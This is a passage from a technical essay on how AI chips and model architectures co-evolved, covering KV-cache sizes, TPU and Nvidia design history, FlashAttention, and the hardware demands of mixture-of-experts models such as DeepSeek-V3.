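The whole text is available during training, so a Transformer can predict the next token at every position at once. A mask keeps each prediction from using later tokens by setting their attention scores to minus infinity, which softmax turns into weights of zero. *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (2025) shows that this parallel computation gives the same result as processing the sequence token by token.

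The Transformer made the matrix multiplications much larger. Vaswani's team trained it on batches of about 25,000 tokens in each language, so the first layer of a feed-forward block multiplied about 25,000 rows of data by a 512 × 2,048 weight matrix. The LSTM that Appleyard and colleagues tested on 64 sequences also had a 512 × 2,048 matrix of recurrent weights, once the four gates' matrices were grouped, but each time step could multiply it by only 64 rows.

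In decode, a Transformer still has to take n steps in order, just as an LSTM does, so the wait had only moved from training to use. Decode also has a cost that the LSTM never had. An LSTM carries a state of the same size after ten words as after ten thousand, while a Transformer keeps a key and a value for every past token in every layer. The size of this KV cache is

bytes per token = 2 × layers × key/value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number

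The 2 is for one key and one value. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, 8 key/value heads and a width of 8,192 divided among 64 query heads, or 128 numbers per head. In a 16-bit format this gives

2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes, or 0.33 MB per token

The 3.1 version accepts 128K tokens (*Parallelization Strategies for Dense LLM Deployment*, 2026). At that length, 131,072 tokens, the cache takes up 42.9 GB. The weights take up 140 GB in the same format, so an Ironwood TPU could hold the model and one full-length conversation, but not two. The TPU needs at least 5.9 milliseconds to read the full cache for every token it writes.

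While chips were being adapted to the Transformer, model designers were also changing the Transformer to use less memory. In the original Transformer, every query head has its own keys and values. Llama 3 70B uses grouped-query attention, in which eight query heads share one set, so its cache is eight times smaller. With 64 separate sets, the full-length conversation would need 344 GB. Meta said it made the change to speed up inference and shrink the cache. Llama 2 13B, which doesn't use sharing, needs about 0.82 MB per token, two and a half times as much as Llama 3 70B, though it has less than a fifth of the parameters. Sharing also raises the arithmetic intensity of attention during decode from about one operation per byte to about eight, which is still far below Ironwood's ridge point of 316.

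### How fast Google's workload changed

Google has published the mix of networks running on its TPUs at several dates. The first four columns below come from *TPU v4* (Jouppi, Kurian and colleagues, 2023), and the last comes from the 2026 retrospective by Jouppi and colleagues.

| Share of TPU work | July 2016, inference | April 2019, both | February 2020, inference | October 2022, training | 2026, training |
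|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptrons and recommenders | 61% | 27% | 25% | 24% | not stated |
| Recurrent | 29% | 21% | 29% | 2% | under 0.5% |
| Convolutional | 5% | 24% | 18% | 12% | not stated |
| Transformer | none | 21% | 28% | 57% | 74% |

According to the retrospective, the Transformer took 15 months to reach a 21 per cent share, counting from the paper's conference publication in December 2017. The paper had been public since June, so 22 months is a fairer figure. The retrospective also rounds the 2022 share up to 60 per cent.

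The table makes the disappearance of recurrent networks look more sudden than it was, because some columns measure training and others measure inference, and companies keep serving old models after they stop training new ones of that kind. But the February 2020 column shows the risk of planning a chip around current use. Recurrent networks were then the largest group in Google's inference work, one point ahead of Transformers. A designer who planned a chip for that mix would have delivered it in 2022 or 2023, by which time Google had almost stopped training recurrent networks.

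### Why the TPU v2 design lasted

TPU v2 entered service in May 2017, a month before the Transformer paper appeared. Jouppi and colleagues argue in the retrospective that TPU v2's basic design suited everything that followed, and that the same block diagram still describes Ironwood.

Every training TPU from v2 to Ironwood has two large cores that share the high-bandwidth memory. Each core has a scalar unit that reads the instructions, a vector unit for element-wise work and one or more matrix units. The compiler decides what to copy into on-chip memory and when, whereas in an ordinary processor automatic caches do this. Links on the chip connect it to neighbouring chips without separate switches.

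Most of the later changes were increases in size or number. TPU v2 had two matrix units of 128 × 128 cells, and Ironwood has four of 256 × 256. Main memory grew from 16 to 192 GiB, and a full supercomputer from 256 chips to 9,216. On-chip memory only quadrupled, because memory cells shrank more slowly than logic. The retrospective gives a 3,600-fold rise in the supercomputer's peak speed, but this compares 8-bit operations on Ironwood with 16-bit operations on TPU v2. With BF16 on both, the rise is about 1,800-fold.

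Larger grids suit Transformers well, though they would have been a poor choice for the LSTM whose 600 × 600 matrices wasted much of TPU v1. The feed-forward matrices of Llama 3 70B measure 8,192 × 28,672. Both dimensions are multiples of 256, so every block fills a 256 × 256 grid.

Jouppi and colleagues list six early decisions that other makers of training chips also adopted, in order of importance:

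1. Systolic arrays for matrix multiplication.
2. Short number formats that favour range over precision. BF16 spends 8 of its 16 bits on the exponent, which sets the range, and 7 on the fraction. The older standard 16-bit format has 5 and 10.
3. High-bandwidth memory.
4. Dedicated fast links between chips.
5. On-chip memory under software control.
6. Vector units for everything that isn't matrix multiplication.

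None of these depends on convolution, recurrence or attention. A new architecture's unusual functions usually run on the vector unit, which Google made more general over time. In TPU v2, each lane of the vector unit had two arithmetic units that could each do only some operations. Ironwood has four per lane, each of which can do all of them.

Google had considered specializing the first TPU further. In *The Big, the Small, and the Not Right at All*, a conference talk, Jouppi (2024) recalled proposing a hardwired convolution unit for it. The unit would have been more efficient for image recognition, but the idea lasted only a day because researchers kept changing the size and form of their convolutions. Within a couple of years, image recognition was only a small part of the work. Jouppi concluded that it was better to "give up the last 10-20% of optimization" than to build a chip that might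 be obsolete within a year. He told Gartenberg (2024), in *TPU transformation*, a Google article, that the designers didn't know what models would look like in two to eight years but knew they would use "tensor math", meaning arithmetic on large arrays of numbers.

One small part of the TPU was specialized for recommender systems, which choose adverts and videos. These systems begin by looking up words or products in large tables. A lookup might fetch one row of 100 numbers from a table of 80,000 rows, and one model's tables can fill several terabytes spread over many chips. A matrix unit doesn't help with these scattered reads, so TPU v2 included the SparseCore, a set of small processors that fetch rows, combine them and send them between chips. In TPU v4, the SparseCore made recommenders five to seven times faster and used about 5 per cent of the chip's area and power.

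As Transformers spread, Google found other uses for the SparseCore. It now combines results from many chips while the matrix units keep calculating, finds the largest values in a list and handles some small operations in decode. It remained useful beyond its original purpose because moving scattered data is a common problem.

Luck also played some part in this. Google's engineers chose optical switches for TPU v4 mainly so that a machine of 4,096 chips could keep running when parts of it failed. They later found that rearranging the connections for each job sped up language models. The Transformer's inventors had deliberately chosen operations that ran fast on the hardware of 2017, so the Transformer's fit with the TPU isn't independent evidence of foresight by the chip's designers.

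### Nervana and Graphcore

Everyone who wrote the retrospective works for Google, and the design it describes succeeded. If general-purpose matrix hardware was the safe choice, chips that failed in the same years should show what the unsafe choices were. Intel's Nervana and Graphcore's IPU are two well-funded failures.

Intel bought the startup Nervana in 2016. In late 2019 it launched two Nervana chips, one for training and one for inference, which it said it had developed for the needs of customers such as Baidu and Facebook. That December it bought another chip startup, Habana Labs, for what it said was about $2 billion. Intel then cancelled the Nervana line two months after the launch, according to WikiChip Fuse's *Intel Axes Nervana Just Two Months After Launch*.

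Intel said it chose Habana because it offered one highly programmable design for both training and inference, according to CRN's *Intel Axes Nervana AI Chips In Favor Of Habana Labs*. Naveen Rao, who ran Intel's AI platforms group, said the decision followed customer input and that performance was not the main reason, as Tom's Hardware's *Intel Explains Why It Favored Habana over Nervana* reported. Intel had two overlapping product lines and kept the one its customers preferred. Nobody in either account attributes the decision to the Transformer. The emphasis on programmability fits Google's argument, but Intel had just paid $2 billion for Habana and had a reason to praise its design.

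Graphcore, a British startup, is a better test, because it made an explicit bet on how neural networks would change. Its second IPU, from 2020, had 1,472 independent processors and 900 MB of on-chip memory, but no high-bandwidth memory beside the chip. Graphcore told customers that GPUs suited large blocks of dense data, and that the IPU would do well as machine learning moved towards "sparsity & small kernels". Like Baidu's persistent kernels for recurrent networks, the design worked best when a model's weights stayed on the chip. Graphcore's 2023 slides list a bandwidth of 65 TB per second for the on-chip memory of the later Bow IPU, compared with 2 TB per second for the main memory of Nvidia's A100.

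The 900 MB of memory on Graphcore's IPU soon became too small for large models, though The Next Platform (2020), a trade publication, had described it as enough in July 2020. The weights of Llama 3 70B in 16 bits would fill 156 of these chips, and the cache for one full-length conversation would fill another 48. According to XPU.pub, the IPU could reach external memory only indirectly. The networks that became dominant were also dense, with large matrices, the kind Graphcore had said GPUs were good at.

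So Graphcore's forecast about neural networks was wrong, but it is less clear whether that ruined the company. Graphcore had raised more than $700 million, but its revenue peaked at $10 million in 2019, XPU.pub reports, before very large language models had become a big market. The IPU's results on older networks weren't strong either. Graphcore advertised 1.6 times Nvidia's performance per dollar on ResNet, a convolutional network, and 1.3 times on BERT, a Transformer that reads text but doesn't write it. SemiAnalysis' *Graphcore Looks Like A Complete Failure In Machine Learning Training Performance* repeated the comparison with a cheaper Nvidia system and found that the IPU delivered less performance per dollar on both networks. It also reported that Graphcore had much weaker software and trouble with large models and large numbers of chips. Google measured TPU v4 at 4.3 to 4.5 times the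 speed of a Bow IPU system of similar size.

Turing Post instead blames Graphcore's troubles on Nvidia's CUDA software and on large deals that fell through before SoftBank bought Graphcore in 2024. Jon Peddie Research, a market research firm, still considers the IPU's design sound and thinks the problem was distribution.

On this evidence, the change of architecture did not cause Nervana's failure and was one of several causes of Graphcore's. The size of transformers hurt Graphcore more than their use of attention did, since a convolutional network with 70 billion weights would also have overflowed the IPU's memory.

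### Nvidia's route from Tensor Cores to FP4

Nvidia's history tests Google's argument better than either failure does, because Nvidia reached a similar result with a different kind of chip. It announced its first Tensor Cores in May 2017, in the V100 GPU, so it cannot have designed them for the Transformer. Each one multiplied two 4 × 4 matrices and added a third in every clock cycle, with 16-bit inputs and 32-bit sums. Together they could do 125 TFLOP per second, about eight times the chip's ordinary 32-bit speed.

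Later GPUs had faster matrix units and supported number formats with fewer bits. The A100 (2020) reached 312 TFLOP per second at 16-bit precision and added Google's BF16 format. The H100 (2022) reached about 1,000 TFLOP per second at the same precision, and the B200, from the Blackwell generation announced in 2024, reached 2,250.

The H100 also introduced the Transformer Engine, which combines Tensor Cores that can multiply 8-bit numbers with software that scales those numbers. An 8-bit format covers such a narrow range that many values in a network would otherwise overflow or round to zero. The software therefore tracks the largest values in each matrix, multiplies the matrix by a factor that brings them into range, and corrects for the factor afterwards. Operations that need more precision stay in 16 or 32 bits. Despite its name, the Transformer Engine has no circuit for attention, and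 any network that spends its time on large matrix multiplications could use the same method. Blackwell extended the method to FP4, a 4-bit format with only 16 possible values, by giving each small block of numbers its own scaling factor.

Nvidia's chips and Google's TPUs share fast matrix units, short number formats, high-bandwidth memory and fast links, but they differ in most other ways. A TPU has two large cores, while Nvidia's A100 has 108 processors and its B200 has 148. Nvidia's chips also rely partly on automatic caches. Both designs remained in use after the change to Transformers, so their differences can't have been essential.

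GPU and TPU designs have also grown more alike. The TPU v4's 128 × 128 grids use each input 128 times, while the A100's 4 × 4 units use each input only four times and so read on-chip memory more often. Jouppi et al. (2023) suggest that this may partly explain why the A100 needed 1.3 to 1.9 times as much power as TPU v4. Nvidia's later GPUs work on larger blocks, with one instruction covering 64 rows on the H100 and 128 on Blackwell.

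### Compilers, and a kernel for attention

Google also adapted its software. Its XLA compiler has served every training TPU, while the framework above it changed from TensorFlow to JAX, which turns Python functions into programs for XLA. InfoQ's *Ten Lessons from Three Generations of Tensor Processing Units* notes that PyTorch can also use XLA to run models on TPUs. Because XLA recompiles each model for each chip, Google's engineers never had to keep old machine code working, and they made the TPU's instructions more than 50 per cent wider between v2 and Ironwood. For work that the compiler handles badly, Google added Pallas, a language for writing kernels by hand.

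PyTorch gained its own compiler in 2023, which captures parts of an ordinary Python program as a graph and fuses their operations. This removed much of the old trade-off between flexibility and speed in frameworks. But attention needed a better algorithm, which people had to find themselves.

The standard attention program multiplies Q by K and writes the resulting table of scores to main memory. It then reads the scores back to apply softmax, writes out the resulting weights, and reads those back to multiply them by V. With 1,024 tokens and 64 numbers per token in each head, the table has about a million entries, 16 times as many as Q. Fusing these steps is difficult because softmax divides by a total over the whole row, so no weight is final until the program has computed every score in its row.

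Dao, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *FlashAttention*, got round this by correcting the result as they went. Their kernel works in five steps:

1. Load a block of keys and values into on-chip memory.
2. Load a block of queries and compute their scores against those keys.
3. For each query, update three running results: the largest score so far, the sum of the exponentials and the weighted sum of the values. If the largest score has risen, first scale down the old sums to match.
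4. Repeat for the other blocks of queries, then for the next block of keys and values.
5. Keep only the finished outputs and two numbers per query, and never write the table of scores to main memory.

A small case shows that the correction is exact. It uses powers of 2 in place of powers of e, as the GPU kernels do internally. Suppose a query has scores of 1, 0 and 3 for three tokens with values 10, 40 and 20, and the first two tokens are in one block:

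```
first block    largest score 1
               exponentials 2^(1-1) = 1 and 2^(0-1) = 0.5
               sum 1.5, weighted sum 1×10 + 0.5×40 = 30

second block   largest score 3, so scale old sums by 2^(1-3) = 0.25
               sum          0.25×1.5 + 1  = 1.375
               weighted sum 0.25×30  + 20 = 27.5

output         27.5 / 1.375 = 20
```

Computing all three at once gives (2×10 + 1×40 + 8×20) / 11, which is also 20. Subtracting the largest score doesn't change the answer, but it keeps the exponentials from getting too large for the number format.

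Training needs the weights again in the backward pass. FlashAttention recomputes them from Q and K, block by block, which takes extra arithmetic but less time than fetching them. Dao and colleagues measured both passes on an A100 with a medium-sized version of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI:

| | Standard attention | FlashAttention |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (billion FLOP) | 66.6 | 75.2 |
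| Main-memory traffic (GB) | 40.3 | 4.4 |
| Time (milliseconds) | 41.7 | 7.3 |

FlashAttention did 13 per cent more arithmetic than the standard program but finished in less than a fifth of the time. Many earlier methods approximated attention with fewer operations, but often ran no faster because their designers ignored memory traffic. Dao's team proved that, for N tokens, d numbers per head and an on-chip memory of size M, FlashAttention's memory traffic grows as N²d²/M, compared with Nd + N² for the standard program. On typical chips d² is many times smaller than M, so FlashAttention moves much less data. This made long texts practical, although the arithmetic still grows with the square of the sequence length.

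However, experts have to rewrite the kernel for new chips. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) points out that the block sizes depend on each GPU's on-chip memory, and that the third version's 8-bit speed-up is unavailable on the A100. That version was written for the H100, and its matrix instructions do not run on Blackwell.

### Softmax as the bottleneck on Blackwell

Softmax used to be a minor part of the work. For each score it needs one exponential, while the two matrix multiplications in attention need four operations per number in the head, or 512 for a head of 128. On the H100, each processor can do 4,096 matrix operations per clock cycle and 16 exponentials, a ratio of 256 to 1. The B200 doubled the matrix speed and left the exponential unit alone, which makes the ratio exactly 512 to 1. Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues (2026), in *FlashAttention-4*, give the time for one block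 of 128 queries and 128 keys:

matrix multiplications: 4 × 128³ / 8,192 = 1,024 cycles

exponentials: 128² / 16 = 1,024 cycles

A kernel that did the matrix multiplications and the softmax exponentials one after the other would leave the matrix units idle half the time. FlashAttention-4 therefore alternates between two blocks of queries, doing the matrix multiplications for one while it computes softmax for the other. Earlier versions for the H100 did this too, but on that chip the exponentials took only half as long as the matrix work, so they were easier to overlap with it.

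The new kernel also computes 10 to 25 per cent of the exponentials on the ordinary arithmetic units. It splits the exponent into a whole number and a fraction. Raising 2 to a whole number only requires setting the exponent bits of the result. The kernel handles the fraction with a cubic polynomial, which has an error of at most 0.009 per cent. Rounding the result to BF16 already introduces errors of up to 0.39 per cent, so the approximation makes almost no difference. The kernel also saves work by postponing the correction in step 3. It rescales the old sums only when the largest score has risen enough to change them by a factor of more than 256, and the final division still gives the correct result.

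With these changes, Zadouri and colleagues reached 1,613 TFLOP per second on a B200, 71 per cent of its peak, and up to 1.3 times the speed of Nvidia's cuDNN library. The backward pass is limited by on-chip memory bandwidth, which also stayed the same from the H100 to the B200. Each block needs 3,328 cycles for reading and writing and 2,560 for the matrix work. A Blackwell feature that lets two groups of threads share one multiplication cuts the reading and writing to 2,688 cycles.

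Shorter number formats make the imbalance worse because they speed up only the matrix units. In FP4, the B200's matrix work for the block above would take 256 cycles, while the exponentials would still take 1,024. *Hardware-Aware FP4 FlashAttention-4* (2026) identifies softmax as the bottleneck for this reason, and *Fused-Softmax for efficient quantized attention* (2026) reports that softmax limits speed once the format is shorter than 8 bits. Some teams now replace the exponential with an approximation that needs little more than a multiplication and an addition. One version produces an 8-bit result directly, but it covers only a narrow range and lost too much accuracy in Fused-Softmax's tests.

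Nvidia also doubled the number of exponentials its later Blackwell chips, the B300 and GB300, can do per cycle, from 16 to 32. That halves the softmax time for the block to 512 cycles, which is still at least twice as long as the matrix work takes in FP4.

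## Mixture-of-experts models and the move from single chips to racks, 2017 to 2026

Most of a Transformer's weights are in its feed-forward blocks, about four-fifths in the case of Llama 3 70B. In a dense model like this one, every token uses all the weights. A mixture-of-experts model (MoE) replaces the feed-forward block in a layer with many smaller ones, called experts, and sends each token through only a few. Developers can then add weights without adding arithmetic per token. But the extra weights take up memory, and tokens have to travel to the chips that hold their experts.

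### How a router chooses experts

A small weight matrix, the router, gives every expert a score for each token. The layer runs the token through the k experts with the highest scores, weights each output according to the expert's score and adds the results.

Suppose a layer has four experts, k is 2, and a token x gets scores of 0.8, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.5. The layer picks experts 1 and 3. One common rule divides their scores by the sum of the two, which gives 0.8 / 1.4 = 0.57 and 0.6 / 1.4 = 0.43:

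output = 0.57 × expert 1(x) + 0.43 × expert 3(x)

Experts 2 and 4 do no work for this token.

Without some correction, the router tends to send nearly everything to the same few experts. Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, explain that the imbalance feeds itself, because favoured experts train faster and the router then favours them more. It also wastes hardware, since the other chips must wait for the one that holds the popular experts. Shazeer and colleagues added penalties for imbalance to the training error. Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (2021), in *Switch Transformers*, reduced these to one:

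penalty = α × N × (f₁P₁ + f₂P₂ + … + f_N P_N)

N is the number of experts, fᵢ the fraction of tokens sent to expert i, Pᵢ the average probability the router gives it, and α a small constant, 0.01 in their models. With four experts, the part after α equals 1 when tokens and probability are spread evenly, and 4 when one expert gets all of both.

A strong penalty makes the model's predictions worse. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, therefore uses a different correction, which it describes in *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). The router adds a bias to each expert's score, but only when choosing experts. After every training step, the software lowers the bias of overloaded experts by 0.001 and raises that of underused ones by the same amount. In the example, a bias of −0.15 would cut expert 3's score to 0.45, so the token would go to expert 4 instead. The output weights still come from the original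 scores, 0.8 and 0.5. DeepSeek also kept a tiny penalty to prevent extreme imbalance within a single text.

### From LSTMs to DeepSeek-V3

Shazeer and colleagues published their mixture-of-experts (MoE) design in January 2017, five months before the Transformer, and put the experts between two LSTM layers. Their largest model had 137 billion parameters. They identified two hardware problems that MoE models still have. One is that each expert receives too few tokens to keep a matrix unit busy. If each token uses k of n experts, a batch of b tokens gives each expert only about kb/n of them. They reduced this problem by pooling the tokens from all the chips in the cluster before sending them to the experts.

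The other problem was that a GPU cluster's arithmetic speed could be thousands of times its network bandwidth, so it had to do thousands of operations for each value it sent. In an expert with one hidden layer, the number of operations per value depends on the layer's width, so the team made these layers thousands of units wide.

Google researchers had put MoE layers into Transformers by 2018. The Switch Transformer of 2021 simplified the design by sending each token to a single expert. Google's compiler for the TPU needed fixed sizes, so each expert had a fixed number of places:

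places per expert = (tokens in batch / number of experts) × capacity factor

With 1,024 tokens, 128 experts and a capacity factor of 1.25, each expert can process up to ten tokens. Tokens sent to a full expert skip the experts in that layer, but this usually happened to fewer than 1 per cent of tokens. The largest Switch Transformer, Switch-C, had 1.6 trillion parameters and 2,048 experts.

Fedus and colleagues also found that two models with the same FLOP count could run at different speeds. On the same 32 TPU cores, a dense model processed 1,600 examples per second, while a Switch model with equal arithmetic per token processed 1,000. Extra weights also could not fully replace arithmetic. Switch-C scored 87.7 on a reading test, while a related model with a quarter as many weights but about seven times as much arithmetic per text scored 89.6. Fedus and colleagues attributed the slow adoption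 of MoE to complexity, unstable training and communication overhead, and to the success of dense models, which had developed alongside hardware that suited them.

DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, has 61 layers. The first three are dense. Each of the other 58 has one shared expert that every token uses and 256 other experts, of which each token uses eight.

By late 2026 nearly all large models with public designs were mixture-of-experts (MoE) models. Raschka's online catalogue, *LLM Architecture Gallery*, has 23 entries dated October or November 2026. Eighteen are MoE models, including every one with more than 33 billion parameters. Kimi K3.1 Pro uses 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters for each token, Mistral's model uses 52 billion of 1 trillion, and Meta's uses 42 billion of 816 billion. Most of the large ones use between 3 and 6 per cent. The catalogue leaves out closed models,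 for which the evidence is indirect. In *Frontier Inference Clusters* (2026), for instance, the chip startup Etched listed "many-trillion-parameter MoEs" among the frontier workloads for its racks.

### Active and total parameters

DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any given token. Each expert has 44 million parameters, in three matrices of 7,168 × 2,048. There are 257 experts in each of 58 layers, and together they hold 656 billion parameters, 98 per cent of the model. A token uses only nine experts per layer, or 23 billion parameters in total. Attention and the other dense parts account for the remaining 14 billion active parameters.

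The table compares it with Llama 3 70B. Training compute follows the 6ND rule, where N is the number of active parameters.

| | Llama 3 70B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 70 billion | 671 billion |
| Active parameters | 70 billion | 37 billion |
| FLOP to process one token | 140 billion | 74 billion |
| Training tokens | 15 trillion | 14.8 trillion |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
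| Memory for weights in FP8 | 70 GB | 671 GB |
| KV cache per token, 16-bit | 0.33 MB | 0.07 MB |

DeepSeek-V3 has almost ten times as many parameters as Llama 3 70B but took about half the compute to train. Using its total parameter count in the formula would overstate its training compute 18-fold, which matters for laws with compute thresholds. The memory it needs does depend on the total, and its weights fill the memory of more than three Ironwood TPUs. The weights of a dense model with 37 billion parameters would take up less than a fifth of one TPU's memory.

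Google's Gemma 4 family includes a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model and a dense model of similar total size. According to Raschka's *Gemma 4 Architecture and Benchmark Notes*, the MoE model has 25.2 billion parameters and uses 3.8 billion per token, while the dense model has 31 billion. The MoE model scores two to three points lower on three tests and does about an eighth of the arithmetic, but all its experts must still be stored.

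An MoE model can serve a single user on inexpensive hardware, because the chip reads only the active weights for each new token. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, a hardware paper by DeepSeek's engineers (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), reports that the full model can generate nearly 20 tokens per second on a server that has one consumer GPU and costs about $10,000.

This saving disappears with many users, because different tokens need different experts. If the model picked experts at random, tokens from 64 users would need about 87 per cent of the experts in each layer. Each expert would process only one token in 32, so DeepSeek-V3's experts would need about 10,000 simultaneous conversations to reach Ironwood's ridge point in FP8, compared with 316 for a dense model. With 8,192 tokens per conversation, the caches would fill 5.8 TB, so it would take 32 TPUs just to hold everything.

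It would need far more if DeepSeek had not also shrunk the cache. Its method, multi-head latent attention, stores one compressed list of 512 numbers per token and layer, plus 64 numbers that help encode the token's position. The model can reconstruct the keys and values of all its heads from these:

576 numbers × 2 bytes × 61 layers = 70,272 bytes per token

### Two exchanges in every layer

Operators spread the experts over many chips, so every MoE layer needs two exchanges between chips. In the first, called dispatch, each chip sends its tokens to the chips that hold the chosen experts. In the second, called combine, those chips send the results back. Engineers call these all-to-all exchanges because any chip may have to send data to any other. DeepSeek-V3 requires 116 of these exchanges for every token it generates.

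The roofline rule shows how fast the network has to be. DeepSeek represents each token as 7,168 numbers, which it sends to an expert in 8 bits each and returns in 16, so the round trip moves 3 × 7,168 = 21,504 bytes. The expert does 88 million FLOP on the token, or 4,096 FLOP per byte moved. DeepSeek trained the model on Nvidia's H800, which can do about 1,980 TFLOP per second in FP8. Each H800 was connected to other servers at 50 GB per second over InfiniBand, a data-centre network. At that speed, the model would need to do 39,600 FLOP per byte to keep the chip busy, nearly ten times what an expert does. DeepSeek's many narrow experts make this worse, since the arithmetic per byte is proportional to their width.

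### What DeepSeek changed to suit the H800

The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made to comply with US export rules. It has the same 16-bit matrix speed as the H100, but Nvidia cut the bandwidth of NVLink, its fast connection between GPUs, from 900 to 400 GB per second, counting both directions. Within a server of eight GPUs, DeepSeek measured NVLink at about 160 GB per second in each direction, roughly three times the speed of InfiniBand.

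DeepSeek changed the router to fit these speeds. It spread each layer's 256 experts across eight servers and limited each token to experts on at most four of them. A token crosses InfiniBand once for each server it visits, so it makes at most four of these slow crossings instead of eight. NVLink then carries it to the right GPUs within each server. The engineers calculated that a token could visit an average of 3.2 experts per server before NVLink became the bottleneck, so it could have used 13 experts across four servers with the same traffic.

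Even so, training spent about as much time on communication as on computation. DeepSeek wrote a scheduler called DualPipe that processes two batches at once, so that one uses the network while the other uses the matrix units. The team also avoided splitting matrices across GPUs during training, because that would have needed more NVLink bandwidth than the H800 had. Zhao and colleagues report that, with these changes, training on 2,048 GPUs ran at about 39 per cent of the GPUs' 16-bit peak. That figure somewhat overstates how fully the GPUs were used, because most of the multiplications were in FP8, which has twice the peak.

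Serving the model also took many chips. DeepSeek's smallest deployment unit was 32 GPUs for prefill and 320 for decode. In the decode unit, each GPU held one expert from each layer, with 64 of the GPUs holding the shared expert and extra copies of popular experts.

DeepSeek's engineers tested an 8-bit logarithmic format for sending tokens that preserved accuracy better than FP8. They dropped it because converting to and from the format takes logarithms and exponentials, which GPUs compute slowly, as FlashAttention's developers also found. The conversion could have added 50 to 100 per cent overhead to the exchange of tokens.

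### What DeepSeek asked of chip makers

Most of DeepSeek's requests concerned moving data. During training, 20 of the H800's 132 internal processors handled only communication, so their Tensor Cores went unused. DeepSeek asked for a separate co-processor to do this work, and for a single network to replace NVLink and InfiniBand, which programmers have to treat differently. It wanted switches that could copy a token to several destinations, so that the GPU would send it only once. It also suggested stacking DRAM on top of the processor.

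Two of DeepSeek's requests concerned the matrix unit. When the H800 adds up FP8 products, it keeps only about 14 bits of the sum. In a test with rows of 4,096 numbers, this caused errors of up to nearly 2 per cent. DeepSeek worked around the problem by moving the partial sums to the ordinary 32-bit units after every 128 products. It asked for more precise sums in hardware, and for Tensor Cores that apply a separate scaling factor to each small block of numbers, which Nvidia's Blackwell chips now do.

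### Racks that act as one machine

Nvidia addressed the communication problem by extending NVLink from a single server to a whole rack. The GB200 NVL72 and its successor, the GB300 NVL72, each connect 72 Blackwell GPUs through switches. Each GPU can send 900 GB per second to the others and can read and write their memory directly. At that bandwidth, a B200 must do about 5,000 FLOP in FP8 per byte sent to stay busy, close to the 4,096 that DeepSeek-V3's experts do.

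Zhao and colleagues estimated how fast DeepSeek-V3 could generate tokens for each user, assuming that each GPU handles 32 tokens at a time and that communication is the bottleneck. Over InfiniBand, the two exchanges in a layer take 121 microseconds, which limits each user to 67 tokens per second. In an NVL72, they take 6.7 microseconds, which raises the limit to about 1,200 tokens per second.

The second figure is too optimistic, because the estimate counts only the time to move the bytes. In *One-Sided Expert-Parallel All-to-All for Mixture-of-Experts Inference over NVLink*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the exchanges on an NVL72 with the newer DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Even with one token per GPU, each exchange took about 17 microseconds, mostly because the GPUs have to coordinate. Putting 17 microseconds into Zhao's formula gives about 480 tokens per second, still seven times the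 InfiniBand limit.

Li and colleagues at Nvidia also tested whether spreading the experts over more GPUs makes a layer faster. Going from 8 GPUs to 64 reduced the experts on each GPU from 48 to 6. At 128 tokens per GPU, a layer then took 103 microseconds instead of 182, because each GPU had fewer weights to read. At one token per GPU, the layer was no faster, since each GPU reads only a few experts' weights in either case.

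Nvidia has not merged the two networks as DeepSeek asked. Outside the rack, each GPU's connection still runs at 100 GB per second, a ninth of the speed inside, so the gap is wider than on the H800. Li's method works only if all the experts fit within one NVLink group.

Google had been building its TPUs into large machines since 2017. An Ironwood pod has 9,216 chips, and software can address all 1.77 petabytes of their memory directly, according to Jouppi and colleagues. MoE traffic resembles the all-to-all transfers that the SparseCores already handled for recommender systems. But a TPU connects directly only to its six neighbours. The links between the two halves of a 64-chip Ironwood block provide 100 GB per second per chip, while those between the two halves of a full pod provide only about 17 GB per second per chip. The pod therefore has far more memory than an NVL72 but much less bandwidth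 between distant chips, so it matters more where Google places the experts.

### Variant or new architecture

*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* describes the model as "still within the Transformer" framework, which seems right because the model keeps the attention layers and the overall stack, and its experts are ordinary feed-forward blocks. Developers have also used MoE layers outside the standard Transformer, with LSTMs in 2017 and in the hybrid models of 2026, so MoE is better understood as a component that fits into several architectures.

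MoE made little difference to the matrix unit, because both dimensions of DeepSeek-V3's expert matrices are multiples of 256 and so fill Ironwood's grids as well as Llama's matrices do. It changed a great deal for the people who buy and build AI systems, since a chip's peak speed is now a less reliable guide to what a system can do. The H800 and the H100, for example, have the same 16-bit peak speed but very different links between chips.

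Software makes a similar difference. Li and colleagues ran one layer of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on eight B300 GPUs, with one token per GPU. The layer took 75 microseconds with DeepSeek's separate communication and computation kernels, including 49 for exchanges between the GPUs, and 37 microseconds with Nvidia's new kernels. At 4,096 tokens per GPU, the exchanges still took 45 per cent of the time with Nvidia's kernels, and DeepSeek's fused kernel, which sends data while the Tensor Cores work, was about a third faster.

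## Rivals to the Transformer and whether hardware holds them back, 2019 to 2026

Mixture-of-experts models spread easily in part because each expert is an ordinary feed-forward block, for which fast kernels already existed. An architecture built from unfamiliar operations starts without fast kernels. If that alone can make it fail, the Transformer may have stayed dominant for so long more because of chips and compilers than because of its own merits.

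### Capsule networks and the hardware lottery

In *Machine Learning Systems are Stuck in a Rut* (2019), Paul Barham and Michael Isard of Google argued that neural network software had come to run familiar models very well and everything else badly. Their main example was the capsule network, a proposed successor to the convolutional network.

An ordinary convolutional network stores one number per channel at each position in an image, which measures how strongly some pattern is present there. A capsule network stores a small group of numbers, often a 4 × 4 matrix, which also describes the pose of the detected part, such as its angle. Each capsule multiplies this matrix by learned weights to predict the pose of a larger object, so the capsules for a nose and a mouth would each predict the pose of a face. A procedure called routing then compares the predictions over several rounds and gives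 more weight to those that agree.

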